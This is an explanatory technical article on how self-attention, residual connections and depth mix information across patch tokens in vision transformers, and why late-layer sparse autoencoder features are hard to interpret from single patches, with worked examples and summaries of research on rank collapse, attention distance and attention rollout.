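# How self-attention spreads context across an image, and why deep vision-transformer features are hard to read from single patches

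## How a vision transformer turns an image into mixed tokens

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, keeps one vector of numbers for each patch, and updates all of these vectors together, layer after layer. In later layers, a vector's own patch is sometimes a misleading guide to what the vector represents. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature labeled "Despair" that activates most strongly on a patch of bare floor. Someone who saw only that patch would name the feature something like "floor", but the evidence for despair, spilled pills and a frowning face, is elsewhere in the picture.

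Information about pills can end up in the vector for a piece of floor because of the vision transformer's architecture, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From pixels to tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, where it works on a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible and named the result the Vision Transformer, or ViT.

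ViT first splits an image into square patches and treats them as a sequence. Using single pixels would make the sequence too long. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each with each would take about 2.5 billion comparisons. If a patch measures P pixels on a side, an image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. With 16-pixel patches, the same 224 by 224 image gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, which take only 38,416 comparisons.

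Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. The network multiplies this list by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a fixed-length vector called the patch embedding. Its length is 768 in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large. At this stage, each embedding depends only on its own patch.

The patch embedding also doesn't record where the patch was, and attention by itself ignores order. So the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to each place in the sequence. These vectors start training without any information about rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. The sum of the patch embedding and the position embedding is the initial patch token. The vector at that place is still called a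 "patch token" in all later layers, whatever it then contains.

The model adds a [CLS] token (short for "class") to the 196 patch tokens. It is a learned vector that does not correspond to any part of the image. Its final state usually serves as a summary of the whole image, and a standard classifier uses only that state to predict the class. Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, point out that the final states of the patch tokens therefore receive no direct supervision, so training does not directly reward them for describing their patches. They add that large pretrained models still mostly use this plain design, although more elaborate ones exist.

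### One attention step by hand

Attention moves information between tokens. From each token the network computes three further vectors, using three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, including its own. It divides these scores by the square root of d, the length of the query, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. For all tokens at once:

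$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results in its row. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d because they suspected that vectors with many components produce large dot products, which leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

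Suppose an image has only three tokens, each made of two invented numbers: floor (2, 0), pills (0, 2) and face (0, 1). The first number might measure flooring and the second some sign of distress. For simplicity, each token's value is the token itself. The floor token has the query (1, 1), and its update goes as follows.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
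|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | (2, 0) |
| Pills | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.58 | (0, 2) |
| Face | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.28 | (0, 1) |

The weighted average is 0.14 × (2, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 2) + 0.28 × (0, 1) = (0.28, 1.44). The other two tokens go through the same calculation at the same time, each with its own query.

No weight in the table is zero, because e to any power is positive, so every token takes in at least a trace of every other token in every layer. The floor patch also matters more than its weight of 0.14 suggests, because its token supplied the query used to compute all three weights. If the patch showed carpet instead, the query would change, and so would the share that comes from the pills. The floor patch therefore affects even the second number, though its own value contributed nothing to it.

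### Heads, the MLP and the residual connection

Each layer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every token has 12 sets of attention weights per layer. The queries, keys and values in each head have length 64. The layer joins the 12 outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix, which mixes the heads' results into a vector of length 768. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single weighted average blurs what it averages, whereas separate heads can draw different kinds of information from different positions.

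The MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention and consists of two learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each token separately, with the same weights, so it moves no information between tokens. However, it can combine information that attention has already brought into a token. If one number in the floor token represents pills and another represents a frowning face, the MLP can compute a third that is high only when both are present. A patch's token can therefore have a feature that depends on two objects even if the patch contains neither.

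The network adds the output of each of these steps to the token that went in. This is the residual connection. Leaving out a normalization that rescales the tokens before each step, one layer does this to the set of tokens x:

$$x' = x + \text{attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

For the floor token, the first of the two steps gives (2, 0) + (0.28, 1.44) = (2.28, 1.44). The residual connection keeps all of the token's original content, and the second number, previously zero, is now 1.44. Without the connection, the token would be (0.28, 1.44), with little of the floor left in it.

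Over the 12 layers of ViT-Base, a patch token's final state is its initial state plus 24 such updates. We can therefore reasonably expect some connection between a late token and its patch, but it may be weak because the updates may be many times larger than the initial state or may partly cancel it.

### Convolution and attention compared

Before ViT, most image networks were convolutional. A convolution computes each new value from a small window around the same place, often 3 by 3 pixels. The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its value. With 3 by 3 windows, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. At that rate, a network needs 112 layers to cover the width of a 224-pixel image. Real convolutional networks need fewer layers because they shrink the image along the way. In a vision transformer, the token in the top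 left corner can draw on information from the bottom right corner at the first attention step.

But a unit can be within reach of a pixel and barely be influenced by it, as work on convolutions showed before ViT existed. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed how much a unit's value changes when a given input pixel changes slightly. Pixels at the centre of the field reach the unit by many paths and pixels at the edge by very few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The region with noticeable influence, called the effective receptive field, grows only with the square root of the number of layers. For 112 layers of 3-by-3 windows with equal weights, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 8.6 pixels, inside a theoretical field 225 pixels wide. The formula is derived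 for simplified networks, and they observed the effective field growing during training, so the 8.6-pixel figure should not be taken as typical of trained models.

Attention has no such built-in decline with distance. Its weights depend on queries and keys, so a distant token whose key matches the query can receive more weight than a near one. The architecture doesn't determine whether a trained vision transformer will attend to distant tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance, which is the average distance between a token and the places it attends to, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers, they found some heads that attended to most of the image and others that attended to nearby tokens.

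### Naming a feature from where it is active

The single numbers in a real token seldom have a clean meaning of their own, because networks appear to store more concepts than a vector has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained afterwards, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the form

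$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalizing the total activation, so that most entries of f(x) end up at zero. An SAE feature is one dictionary direction, with an activation value at every token. The SAE handles one token at a time and does no mixing. If a feature's activation at the floor depends on the pills, the transformer had already carried that information there.

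Each patch token has a position in the image, so a feature's activations can be displayed as a picture, called an activation map. The natural next step is to look at the patches where the map is brightest. Local reading means interpreting an activation from the appearance of the patch where it occurs, most commonly by naming a feature from the patches where it is most active. Stevens and colleagues inspect the highest-activating image patches for each feature. They also suppress features and watch how the model's output changes. This tests a feature's causal effect on later computation, but does not show which pixels produced the activation.

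In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the eleventh of twelve layers in CLIP, a model that pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. They lay a feature's activations over the image as a soft mask and write that the mask "highlights the contributing patches". The mask shows only where the feature is active, though "contributing" implies that those patches made it active.

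Researchers still interpret features from single patches, and have begun to automate the process. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have a captioning model describe each cell as a close-up, without its surroundings. A language model uses the captions and activations to name a feature, then tries to predict the feature's activations on other images from that name and the new captions. For an SAE trained on the vision model DINOv2 and tested on photographs of birds, predicted and true activations correlated at 0.35. When the captions were shuffled, the correlation fell to −0.01. A cell's appearance therefore carries some information about where a feature is active, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Evidence from outside the cell might account for some of it, but so might poor captions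 or a weak language model, and the experiment cannot separate these.

### Three claims about mixing

People often argue that a late activation cannot be understood from its patch because attention mixes information across the image. This argument involves at least three claims, which need different support.

The attention formula allows a patch token to receive information from distant patches starting in the first layer, so no experiment is needed to show that it *can*.

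How much distant information a token receives depends on the trained weights and the image. Softmax weights are never zero, so attention always includes distant tokens to some degree. The attention weight alone doesn't measure how much information is transferred, because a large weight on a token with a small value vector transfers almost nothing. Even a sizeable transfer may be small compared with what the residual connection preserves.

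The claim that the token's own patch *no longer explains* the activation is much stronger than the other two and does not follow from them. In the worked example, the floor token took in a lot from other tokens and became (2.28, 1.44). A feature that depends on the first number is still about the floor, so it can be read correctly from the local patch. But a feature at the same token and layer that depends on the second number would be misread that way, because its activation comes from the values of the pills and the face. Whether the patch explains the activation can therefore differ from feature to feature, and Han and colleagues themselves describe most SAE features as localized.

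A plausible label also does not show whether a feature can be explained from a single patch. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a feature labelled "dog", which may reflect evidence from the whole animal or mainly a local texture such as fur. In both cases, the most active patch could show part of a dog and the label would look right, but only the fur feature could be explained from that patch alone.

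## What theory says about stacking attention layers

By the late layers, a patch token has gone through a dozen or more attention steps. Whether the floor token still mainly represents the floor depends on how those steps combine, and part of the answer follows from the architecture alone.

### Depth as a product of mixing matrices

For N tokens, we can write one layer as an N by N matrix M. The entry in row i and column j is the share of the new token i that comes from the old token j, so each row adds up to 1. A second layer then mixes tokens that are already mixtures. If a tenth of the floor token's new state comes from the face token, and a fifth of the face token's state came from the pills one layer earlier, then a fiftieth of the floor token comes from the pills by this route. Matrix multiplication adds up all such routes, so L layers amount to the product of their L matrices. Row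 i of the product lists how much each patch contributes to the final token i. The diagonal entry in that row is the own-patch weight.

One idealised case is simple enough to solve completely. Suppose that every layer keeps a share r of each token and replaces the rest with the average over all N tokens:

$$M = rI + (1-r)J$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is, and J is the matrix whose entries are all 1/N, which replaces every token with the average. Averaging a second time changes nothing, so J² = J, and two layers give

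$$M^2 = r^2 I + \big(2r(1-r) + (1-r)^2\big)J = r^2 I + (1-r^2)J$$

The same step repeated L times gives

$$M^L = r^L I + (1-r^L)J, \qquad \text{own-patch weight} = r^L + \frac{1-r^L}{N}$$

The first term is the part of the token that stayed in place through every layer. The second is the part the patch gets back from the average, as one of its N contributors. The results for 196 patches are as follows.

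| Share kept per layer (r) | Own patch, 12 layers | Each other patch, 12 layers | Own patch, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.007 | 0.0051 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 0.073 | 0.0048 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.0023 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.0006 | 0.79 |

How thoroughly tokens mix depends on the strength of the residual path, r, as well as on depth. After 12 layers, a token's own patch can supply almost nine tenths of it or barely more than any other patch does, depending on r. A network with r = 0.95 would need about 120 layers to mix its tokens as thoroughly as 12 layers do at r = 0.6. At r = 0.95 and 12 layers, a token's own patch outweighs any other single patch by about 230 to 1, but the other 195 patches together supply 46% of the token.

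If the kept share varies between layers, r^L becomes the product of the separate shares. If successive layers replace 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of each token, the share of the original token left after T layers is 1/(T+1), which goes to zero as T grows. If they replace 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that share never falls below one half. The replaced shares add up to infinity in the first case and to a finite number in the second.

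Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that this sum also determines the outcome for a more realistic kind of attention. They studied language models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and assumed bounds on the size of the weights. If the total amount of mixing is finite, every token keeps some weight on itself at any depth. If it is infinite, all the weight ends up on the first token. Tokens in a vision transformer can also attend to later tokens, so the weight would spread over the patches instead. The theorem is of limited use for a model with 12 layers because it concerns infinite depth. For example, any constant amount of mixing eventually leads to collapse, but at r = 0.99 a patch still has a weight of 0.89 on itself after 12 layers.

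The uniform average is a reasonable first approximation of an untrained network, because queries and keys are unrelated before training and attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens it can reach. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, used this to derive the same kind of matrix power for language models, and compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B. Gradients measured each earlier input's influence, meaning how much the last token's final state changes when that input changes slightly. Predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. After training, the broad shape remained, but with sharp spikes where one document ended and another began.

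It also differs from a real layer, which adds an update to a token instead of replacing a share of it. If the value vectors are small, r is in effect close to 1, however widely the attention is spread. If the update points against the token, it can cancel content, which a matrix of positive shares cannot represent. The choice of r therefore matters when researchers trace attention through the layers of a trained model. Attention rollout, a common method, fixes r at one half. With uniform attention, a token's weight on its own patch would then be only 0.005 after 12 layers.

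Trained attention also depends on the image. A uniform average gives a patch showing the pills the same weight as a patch of blank wall, whereas a trained head can take most of its update from a single patch. A head can also take most of its update from the token's immediate neighbours, in which case the token would still describe its own region even if its own patch had little weight.

The theory also leaves out the MLPs, which can amplify a small component of a token and suppress a large one. A patch that supplies 1% of a token's state could therefore determine whether a feature is active at that token.

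### Rank collapse

With r = 0, the idealised network makes all tokens identical after one layer. Real attention isn't a uniform average, but Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) argued in *Attention is not all you need* that tokens still converge very quickly in a stack of attention layers without residual connections.

They considered networks made only of attention layers, with no residual connections and no MLPs. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens. To measure how far the tokens are from being identical, subtract from every row the one vector x that leaves the smallest remainder:

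$$\text{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^{\top}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. Dong and colleagues call this remainder the residual, though it has nothing to do with the residual connection. If it is zero, all tokens are the same, and X has rank 1, which means that every row is a multiple of a single vector. For a network with L layers and H heads, their bound is

$$\|\text{res}(X^{L})\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^{L}-1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X)\|^{3^{L}}$$

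Here β limits the size of the weight matrices, d is the dimension of the queries, and the bars stand for a composite norm, the square root of the product of two standard matrix norms. The exponent 3^L grows exponentially with depth, so Dong and colleagues describe the convergence as doubly exponential.

If c is the fraction in brackets, one layer turns a remainder of size ρ into one of size at most cρ³. This bound shrinks from layer to layer only if cρ² is below 1. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it falls to 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three. With ρ = 2, it rises to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't guarantee that the remainder shrinks. In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the range the theorem covers.

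The cube comes from a feedback effect in which attention mixes tokens more uniformly as they become more alike. Each token is the shared vector x plus its own deviation. Softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row, so the parts of a token's scores that are the same for every key have no effect. The remaining scores have one part that depends only on the key and another that depends on the deviations of both tokens. If the second part were zero, every token would have the same attention weights and compute the same average. That part is a product of two deviations, so it becomes very small once the deviations are small. The layer then applies these nearly identical weights to the deviations themselves, which adds a third factor.

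To handle several heads, Dong and colleagues split the network into paths. A path picks one head in each layer, and the output is the sum over all paths:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{\text{path}} P_{\text{path}}\, X\, W_{\text{path}} + \mathbf{1}b^{\top}$$

P_path is the product of the attention matrices along the path and does all of the path's mixing between tokens. W_path is the product of the value and output matrices and acts on each token separately. The last term adds the same vector b to every token. Without residual connections, every path passes through L attention layers and collapses.

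A residual connection lets a path skip a layer. The number of paths that go through attention in exactly l layers is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L, times H^l, where H is the number of heads per layer. ViT-Base, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have one path with no attention, 144 with one attention step, 9,504 with two, and about 9 trillion with all twelve. These counts leave out the MLPs, which make the split into paths inexact. The path without attention carries the patch embedding unmixed, and it is the only one that can keep the tokens distinct.

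Dong and colleagues proved that for infinitely many choices of weights, the remainder doesn't shrink at any depth. In their simple example, all value matrices are zero, so attention adds nothing. This shows that collapse is avoidable, but not whether trained weights avoid it. They left finding a useful lower bound as an open problem.

Dong and colleagues also removed the residual connections from three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and ran excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through them. The tokens converged rapidly in all three, whether the models were trained or not. The MLPs did little to prevent this, but the researchers caution that the MLPs' inputs were unlike those used in training.

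In another experiment they trained small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points. At test time they kept only paths of one length. Paths with a single attention step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The path with no attention was useless, probably because the tasks require information from other tokens. If vision transformers behaved the same way, a token in a late layer would consist mostly of its own content plus information that had passed through only one or two attention steps. Whether they do is very uncertain, because these models were tiny and each path was tested without the others it was trained with.

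The doubly exponential rate is less certain than the collapse itself. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) report gaps in the proof. Dong and colleagues confirmed that one step needs an unstated assumption, that certain differences between attention scores are at most 1. For another step, Wang and colleagues give a two-by-two counterexample in which a quantity that should be at most 3 equals 4. They were still discussing that step with Dong and colleagues when they wrote the paper.

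### Attention as a low-pass filter

Wang and colleagues derive collapse differently, specifically for vision transformers. In signal processing, a low-pass filter weakens rapid variation and lets slow variation through. Their definition is stricter. They take one component of every token, which gives one number per patch, and split these numbers into their average and the deviations from it. They call the deviations the high-frequency component, although these include even a gradual brightening from one side of the picture to the other. An attention matrix is a low-pass filter by their definition if applying it repeatedly makes the deviations vanish relative to the average.

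The rows of every softmax attention matrix add up to 1, so a signal that is the same at every patch passes through unchanged. The entries are also all positive, so the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that applying the same matrix repeatedly shrinks any differences between patches toward zero. Suppose there are two patches, and each gives weight 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. Values of 10 and 0 become 7 and 3, then 5.8 and 4.2, then 5.32 and 4.68. The average stays at 5 while the difference falls by 60% at each step.

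The result holds for any queries and keys, but it assumes that one attention matrix is repeated, while a real network computes new attention weights in each layer. Wang and colleagues point out that a product of different attention matrices also has positive entries and rows that add up to 1, so it is a low-pass filter as well. This only means that repeating the whole product would erase the deviations. Deviations can still survive an endless series of different layers. If each token attended mostly to itself and gave 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 of its weight to the average in successive layers, and so on, at least half of its deviation would survive any number of layers, as in the earlier example, even without a residual connection.

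How much smoothing does one layer do? For a single head, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\|\text{HC}[\text{SA}(X)]\| \le \sqrt{\frac{N e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+N-1}}\;\|W_V\|\;\|\text{HC}[X]\|$$

HC stands for the deviations, SA(X) for the output of the head, α for the largest attention score in absolute value, and ‖W_V‖ for the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. With 196 patches and α = 1, the square root is about 2.7, so the formula guarantees smoothing only if the value matrix shrinks every vector to less than 37% of its length. The bound is also loose. When all scores are zero, attention is a plain average and removes the deviations completely, but the square root is 1, so the formula still allows deviations to remain.

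With a residual connection, the factor becomes 1 plus a positive number, so the bound allows the deviations to grow as well as shrink. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call it "inevitable" that the deviations are diluted with depth. They argue that residual connections and MLPs strengthen the average and the deviations equally, so only attention changes their balance, and it favours the average. However, this conclusion doesn't follow from their theorems.

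They also tried to counteract the smoothing by giving every head one trainable number that amplifies whatever distinguishes its attention from plain averaging. This can produce negative weights, which softmax cannot, so the theorem no longer applies. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the change raised the accuracy of DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer, from 79.8% to 80.7%, and that of a 24-layer version from 80.5% to 81.1%. These small gains don't necessarily mean that smoothing leaves most of the differences between patches intact, because the model classifies whole images and may not need the patches to stay distinct.

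### Whether a residual connection is enough

The value matrix can reverse the effect of attention. Suppose that every token attends equally to all tokens and the value matrix multiplies by a number h, so each layer adds h times the average of all tokens to every token. Because every token receives the same addition, the differences between tokens never change, while the average is multiplied by 1 + h in each layer. With h = 0.5, the average grows about 130-fold over 12 layers and far outweighs the differences. With h = −0.5 and the same attention weights, the average shrinks to 1/4,096 of its original size, and the differences are nearly all that remains.

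Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, proved a general version of this. They analysed one layer with fixed attention weights and a residual connection, repeated indefinitely. The outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the combined value and output matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. The tokens become alike if the eigenvalues are all positive, but can stay distinct if they all lie between −1 and 0. Without the residual connection, the tokens always become alike, whatever the eigenvalues.

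Dovonon and colleagues also found that earlier work had defined the problem in three ways, from strict to loose: the tokens converge to the same vector, they converge to the same direction, or they only become multiples of one vector, which is rank collapse. For example, the tokens (1, 2), (3, 6) and (−1, −2) have rank 1 because they are all multiples of (1, 2), but the last points in the opposite direction. The theory allows rank collapse without the other two, so two papers that both report "collapse" may be describing different things.

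This analysis undercuts the claim that smoothing is inevitable, as do the results from the pretrained models they examined, where similarity between tokens rose with depth in most of the vision models but fell in one. The analysis doesn't predict what a given 12-layer model will do, because its results hold in the limit of infinite depth and leave out the MLPs and layer normalization, the rescaling step before attention. Dovonon and colleagues found that negative weights in the normalization can turn a smoothing layer into a sharpening one.

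Researchers disagree about whether layer normalization affects rank collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that it does not, because rescaling cannot raise the rank of a matrix. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes a later result by Wu and colleagues that contradicts this, showing that attention with layer normalization can settle at any rank from 1 up to the maximum. Wu and colleagues also proved that collapse is slower when each token attends only to a local region.

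*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that adding an update through a residual connection does not lower the rank, except for unusual weights such as those close to zero. This protection is limited because rank counts independent directions regardless of how small they are. In the idealised case, M has an inverse whenever r is above zero, so the rank never drops, but at r = 0.6 the differences between tokens still shrink to 0.2% of their original size in 12 layers.

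Most of these results concern simplified or untrained networks. *Force without transmission* (2026) tests trained networks with 9 to 11 million parameters. Weakening the residual connection caused rank collapse. With the connection intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights did. Restoring the connection brought the rank back, but the loss did not return to a healthy level. The networks are small and were all trained on one stream of data, but the result agrees with the theory that the strength of the residual connection is decisive. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) proves that a hidden state carried from layer to layer inside the attention mechanism also reduces collapse, even without residual connections.

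### Similarity and information

Rank collapse and low-pass filtering both describe tokens becoming alike. Reading features from single patches raises a different issue, which is whether a token contains information about other patches and how much it still contains about its own. A token contains information about another patch if changing that patch would change the token, or if someone could predict something about the patch from the token. Tokens becoming alike and tokens gaining information about other patches can each happen without the other, though people often treat them as the same because averaging produces both at once.

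Tokens can be similar without containing any information about each other. For example, a photograph of a blank wall gives nearly identical patch embeddings before any attention layer. If an MLP mapped every token to the same fixed vector, the tokens would be identical but contain no information about any patch, including their own.

For the reverse case, take two tokens, floor and pills, in a layer without a residual connection. Each gives weight 0.99 to the other and 0.01 to itself, and the values are the tokens themselves. The layer nearly swaps the two vectors but shrinks the distance between them by only 2%, so a measure of their similarity would barely change. But the vector at the floor position is now 99% pills, so a local reading would be wrong about almost everything in it. A second layer of the same kind would nearly swap them back and restore the own-patch weight to 0.98, so more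 mixing steps do not always weaken a token's tie to its patch.

Trained networks are unlikely to swap tokens this neatly. In the milder example worked through earlier, the floor token took in information about the pills but stayed distinct from the other tokens.

Tokens can also look almost identical and still keep their local content. Consider (100, 1) and (100, −1), where the first number is a large component that all tokens share and the second depends only on the token's own patch. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is 0.9998, but anyone who knows to look at the second number can still read the local content exactly. If researchers measure high similarity among a real model's late tokens, those tokens may therefore still carry good local information.

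## How far information travels: attention weights and receptive fields

The theory leaves open how much a trained vision transformer mixes its tokens, so researchers have measured it. Their results for late layers seem to conflict. Attention weights suggest that late tokens draw on the whole image, but gradients suggest that a token's own patch still influences it more than any other patch does. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) reports both results for the same family of models, so differences between networks probably don't explain the conflict.

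### Attention distance

Attention distance measures how far across the image a head's attention extends. For one head and one image with N patches, it is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{ij}\,d(i,j)$$

where A_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, and d(i, j) is the distance between their patches. The inner sum is the average distance from token i to the places it attends to, and the outer sum averages this over all tokens. The [CLS] token has no position, so Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, leave it out and rescale the remaining weights in each row to add up to 1. Averaging over many images then gives one number per head.

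If every token attends only to itself, the attention distance is zero. If attention is uniform over a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, the distance is about 117 pixels, just over half the image's width. A head can exceed that only by giving more weight to distant patches.

Attention distance is an average, so heads that spread their attention differently can have the same value. A head that splits its weight evenly between the token's own patch and a patch 200 pixels away has an attention distance of 100 pixels, and so does a head that gives all its weight to patches 100 pixels away.

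Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance on 128 images. It increased with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely across the image. They also tried hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processes the image before the transformer does. Highly local attention was less pronounced in the low layers of these hybrids, so local heads may serve the same function as early convolutions.

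Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images. Their main models had trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million images. The two lowest layers again contained both local and global heads, while all heads in the two highest layers were global.

The local heads did not always appear. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, the Large and Huge models with patches of 16 and 14 pixels, had none in their lowest layers when trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. They also classified images much less accurately. Raghu and colleagues take this as a sign that local information in the early layers matters for good performance, but a shortage of data could also have separately caused the missing heads and the lower accuracy. ViT-B/32, a smaller model with larger patches, still learned local heads from ImageNet alone, so whether they appear seems to depend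 on the size of the dataset relative to the model.

The training method also affects how local attention is. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small vision transformer, with 2.4 million parameters and an 8 by 8 grid of patches, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They divide attention distances by the diagonal of the grid, so uniform attention would score about 0.42. With a plain training recipe, the most local head in the network scored 0.316. When they added CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and adjusts the label to match, the lowest score fell to 0.021. With two further techniques it fell to 0.008, so nearly all of that head's attention stayed on the token's own patch or the patches next to it.

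AutoAugment, which changes the shapes and colours in training images, improved accuracy about as much as CutMix, but by itself lowered the smallest distance only to 0.254. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the early layers to find evidence in small regions, because the rest of the picture may come from a different image. They ran each recipe only once, and the full recipe had a much weaker effect on two other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the deepest heads remained about as global as in the plainly trained model.

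Measurements on recent models are less complete. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compares heads in blocks 6 to 11 of four models, including a ViT-B version of DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained without labels. In DINOv3, the paper's "rebuilding" heads attended on average 0.87 patches nearer than its "carrying" heads. This is 41% of the largest difference between heads in the model, so the largest difference is only about two patches. By the same calculation, it is roughly one patch in each of the other three models. The late heads within each model therefore seem to have a similar reach, but these comparisons don't show whether they are all global or all fairly local.

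### Local heads can carry information a long way

Attention distance describes how far information moves in one layer, but information can also cross an image in short steps over many layers, as it does in a convolutional network. A layer whose heads are all local may still bring in distant content if earlier layers have already moved that content nearby.

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, tested this in V-JEPA, a video transformer with 24 layers and 384 heads. In one version they kept only the half of the heads with the shortest spatial attention distance, and in another only the half with the longest. They then slightly changed the token at the centre of the input and measured how much the tokens along the border of the same time slice changed.

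In the early layers, the border tokens responded more strongly with the long-distance heads, as expected. In later layers, they responded more strongly with the short-distance heads. These heads had passed the change from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the border, where its effect was larger than the one the long-distance heads produced directly.

The comparison may exaggerate how well local heads carry information. Removing half of the heads also disrupts the rest of the network, so without local heads it may respond weakly because it no longer works properly. V-JEPA depends heavily on its local heads. When Yang and colleagues removed the most local quarter of heads, accuracy at recognising actions fell by 43.6 percentage points, compared with 34.3 points when they removed the quarter that ranked as most important individually.

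Replacing the attention weights of the most local quarter of the heads with fixed weights that depended only on the relative position of two tokens restored 56% of the lost accuracy. Much of what these heads do therefore resembles a convolution, which applies the same weights to every input.

### Attention rollout

To estimate where the content of a token in a late layer came from, researchers need to combine the attention weights of all layers. Abnar and Zuidema introduced a three-step method for this, called attention rollout, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), a study of language models.

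1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix A.
2. Average A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection. This gives ½A + ½I.
3. Multiply these matrices from the first layer to the last. Row i of the product gives each patch's share of the final token i.

In the earlier example with three tokens, the floor token's attention weights were 0.14 on itself, 0.58 on the pills and 0.28 on the face. Halving these and then adding ½ to its weight on itself, for the residual connection, gives the first row below. The other two rows are invented.

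| Token after one layer | Share from floor | Share from pills | Share from face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Pills | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Face | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

If a second layer has the same weights, the floor token keeps 0.57 of its own mixture and takes 0.29 of the pills token's and 0.14 of the face token's. The floor patch's share of the floor token is then 0.57 × 0.57 + 0.29 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.36, while the pills' share is 0.43 and the face's is 0.21. After two layers, rollout attributes more of the floor token to the pills than to the floor.

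Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied rollout to the [CLS] token of ViT-L/16. They report that the resulting maps highlight image regions relevant to the class. The same calculation works for any patch token, using that token's row of the product.

Recent papers don't always use "attention rollout" in this sense. *CoME-VL* (2026) computes its "attention rollout" maps for DINOv3 and SigLIP2, another current image encoder, separately for each layer, without multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. The maps therefore show where each layer attends, but not how information accumulates over several layers.

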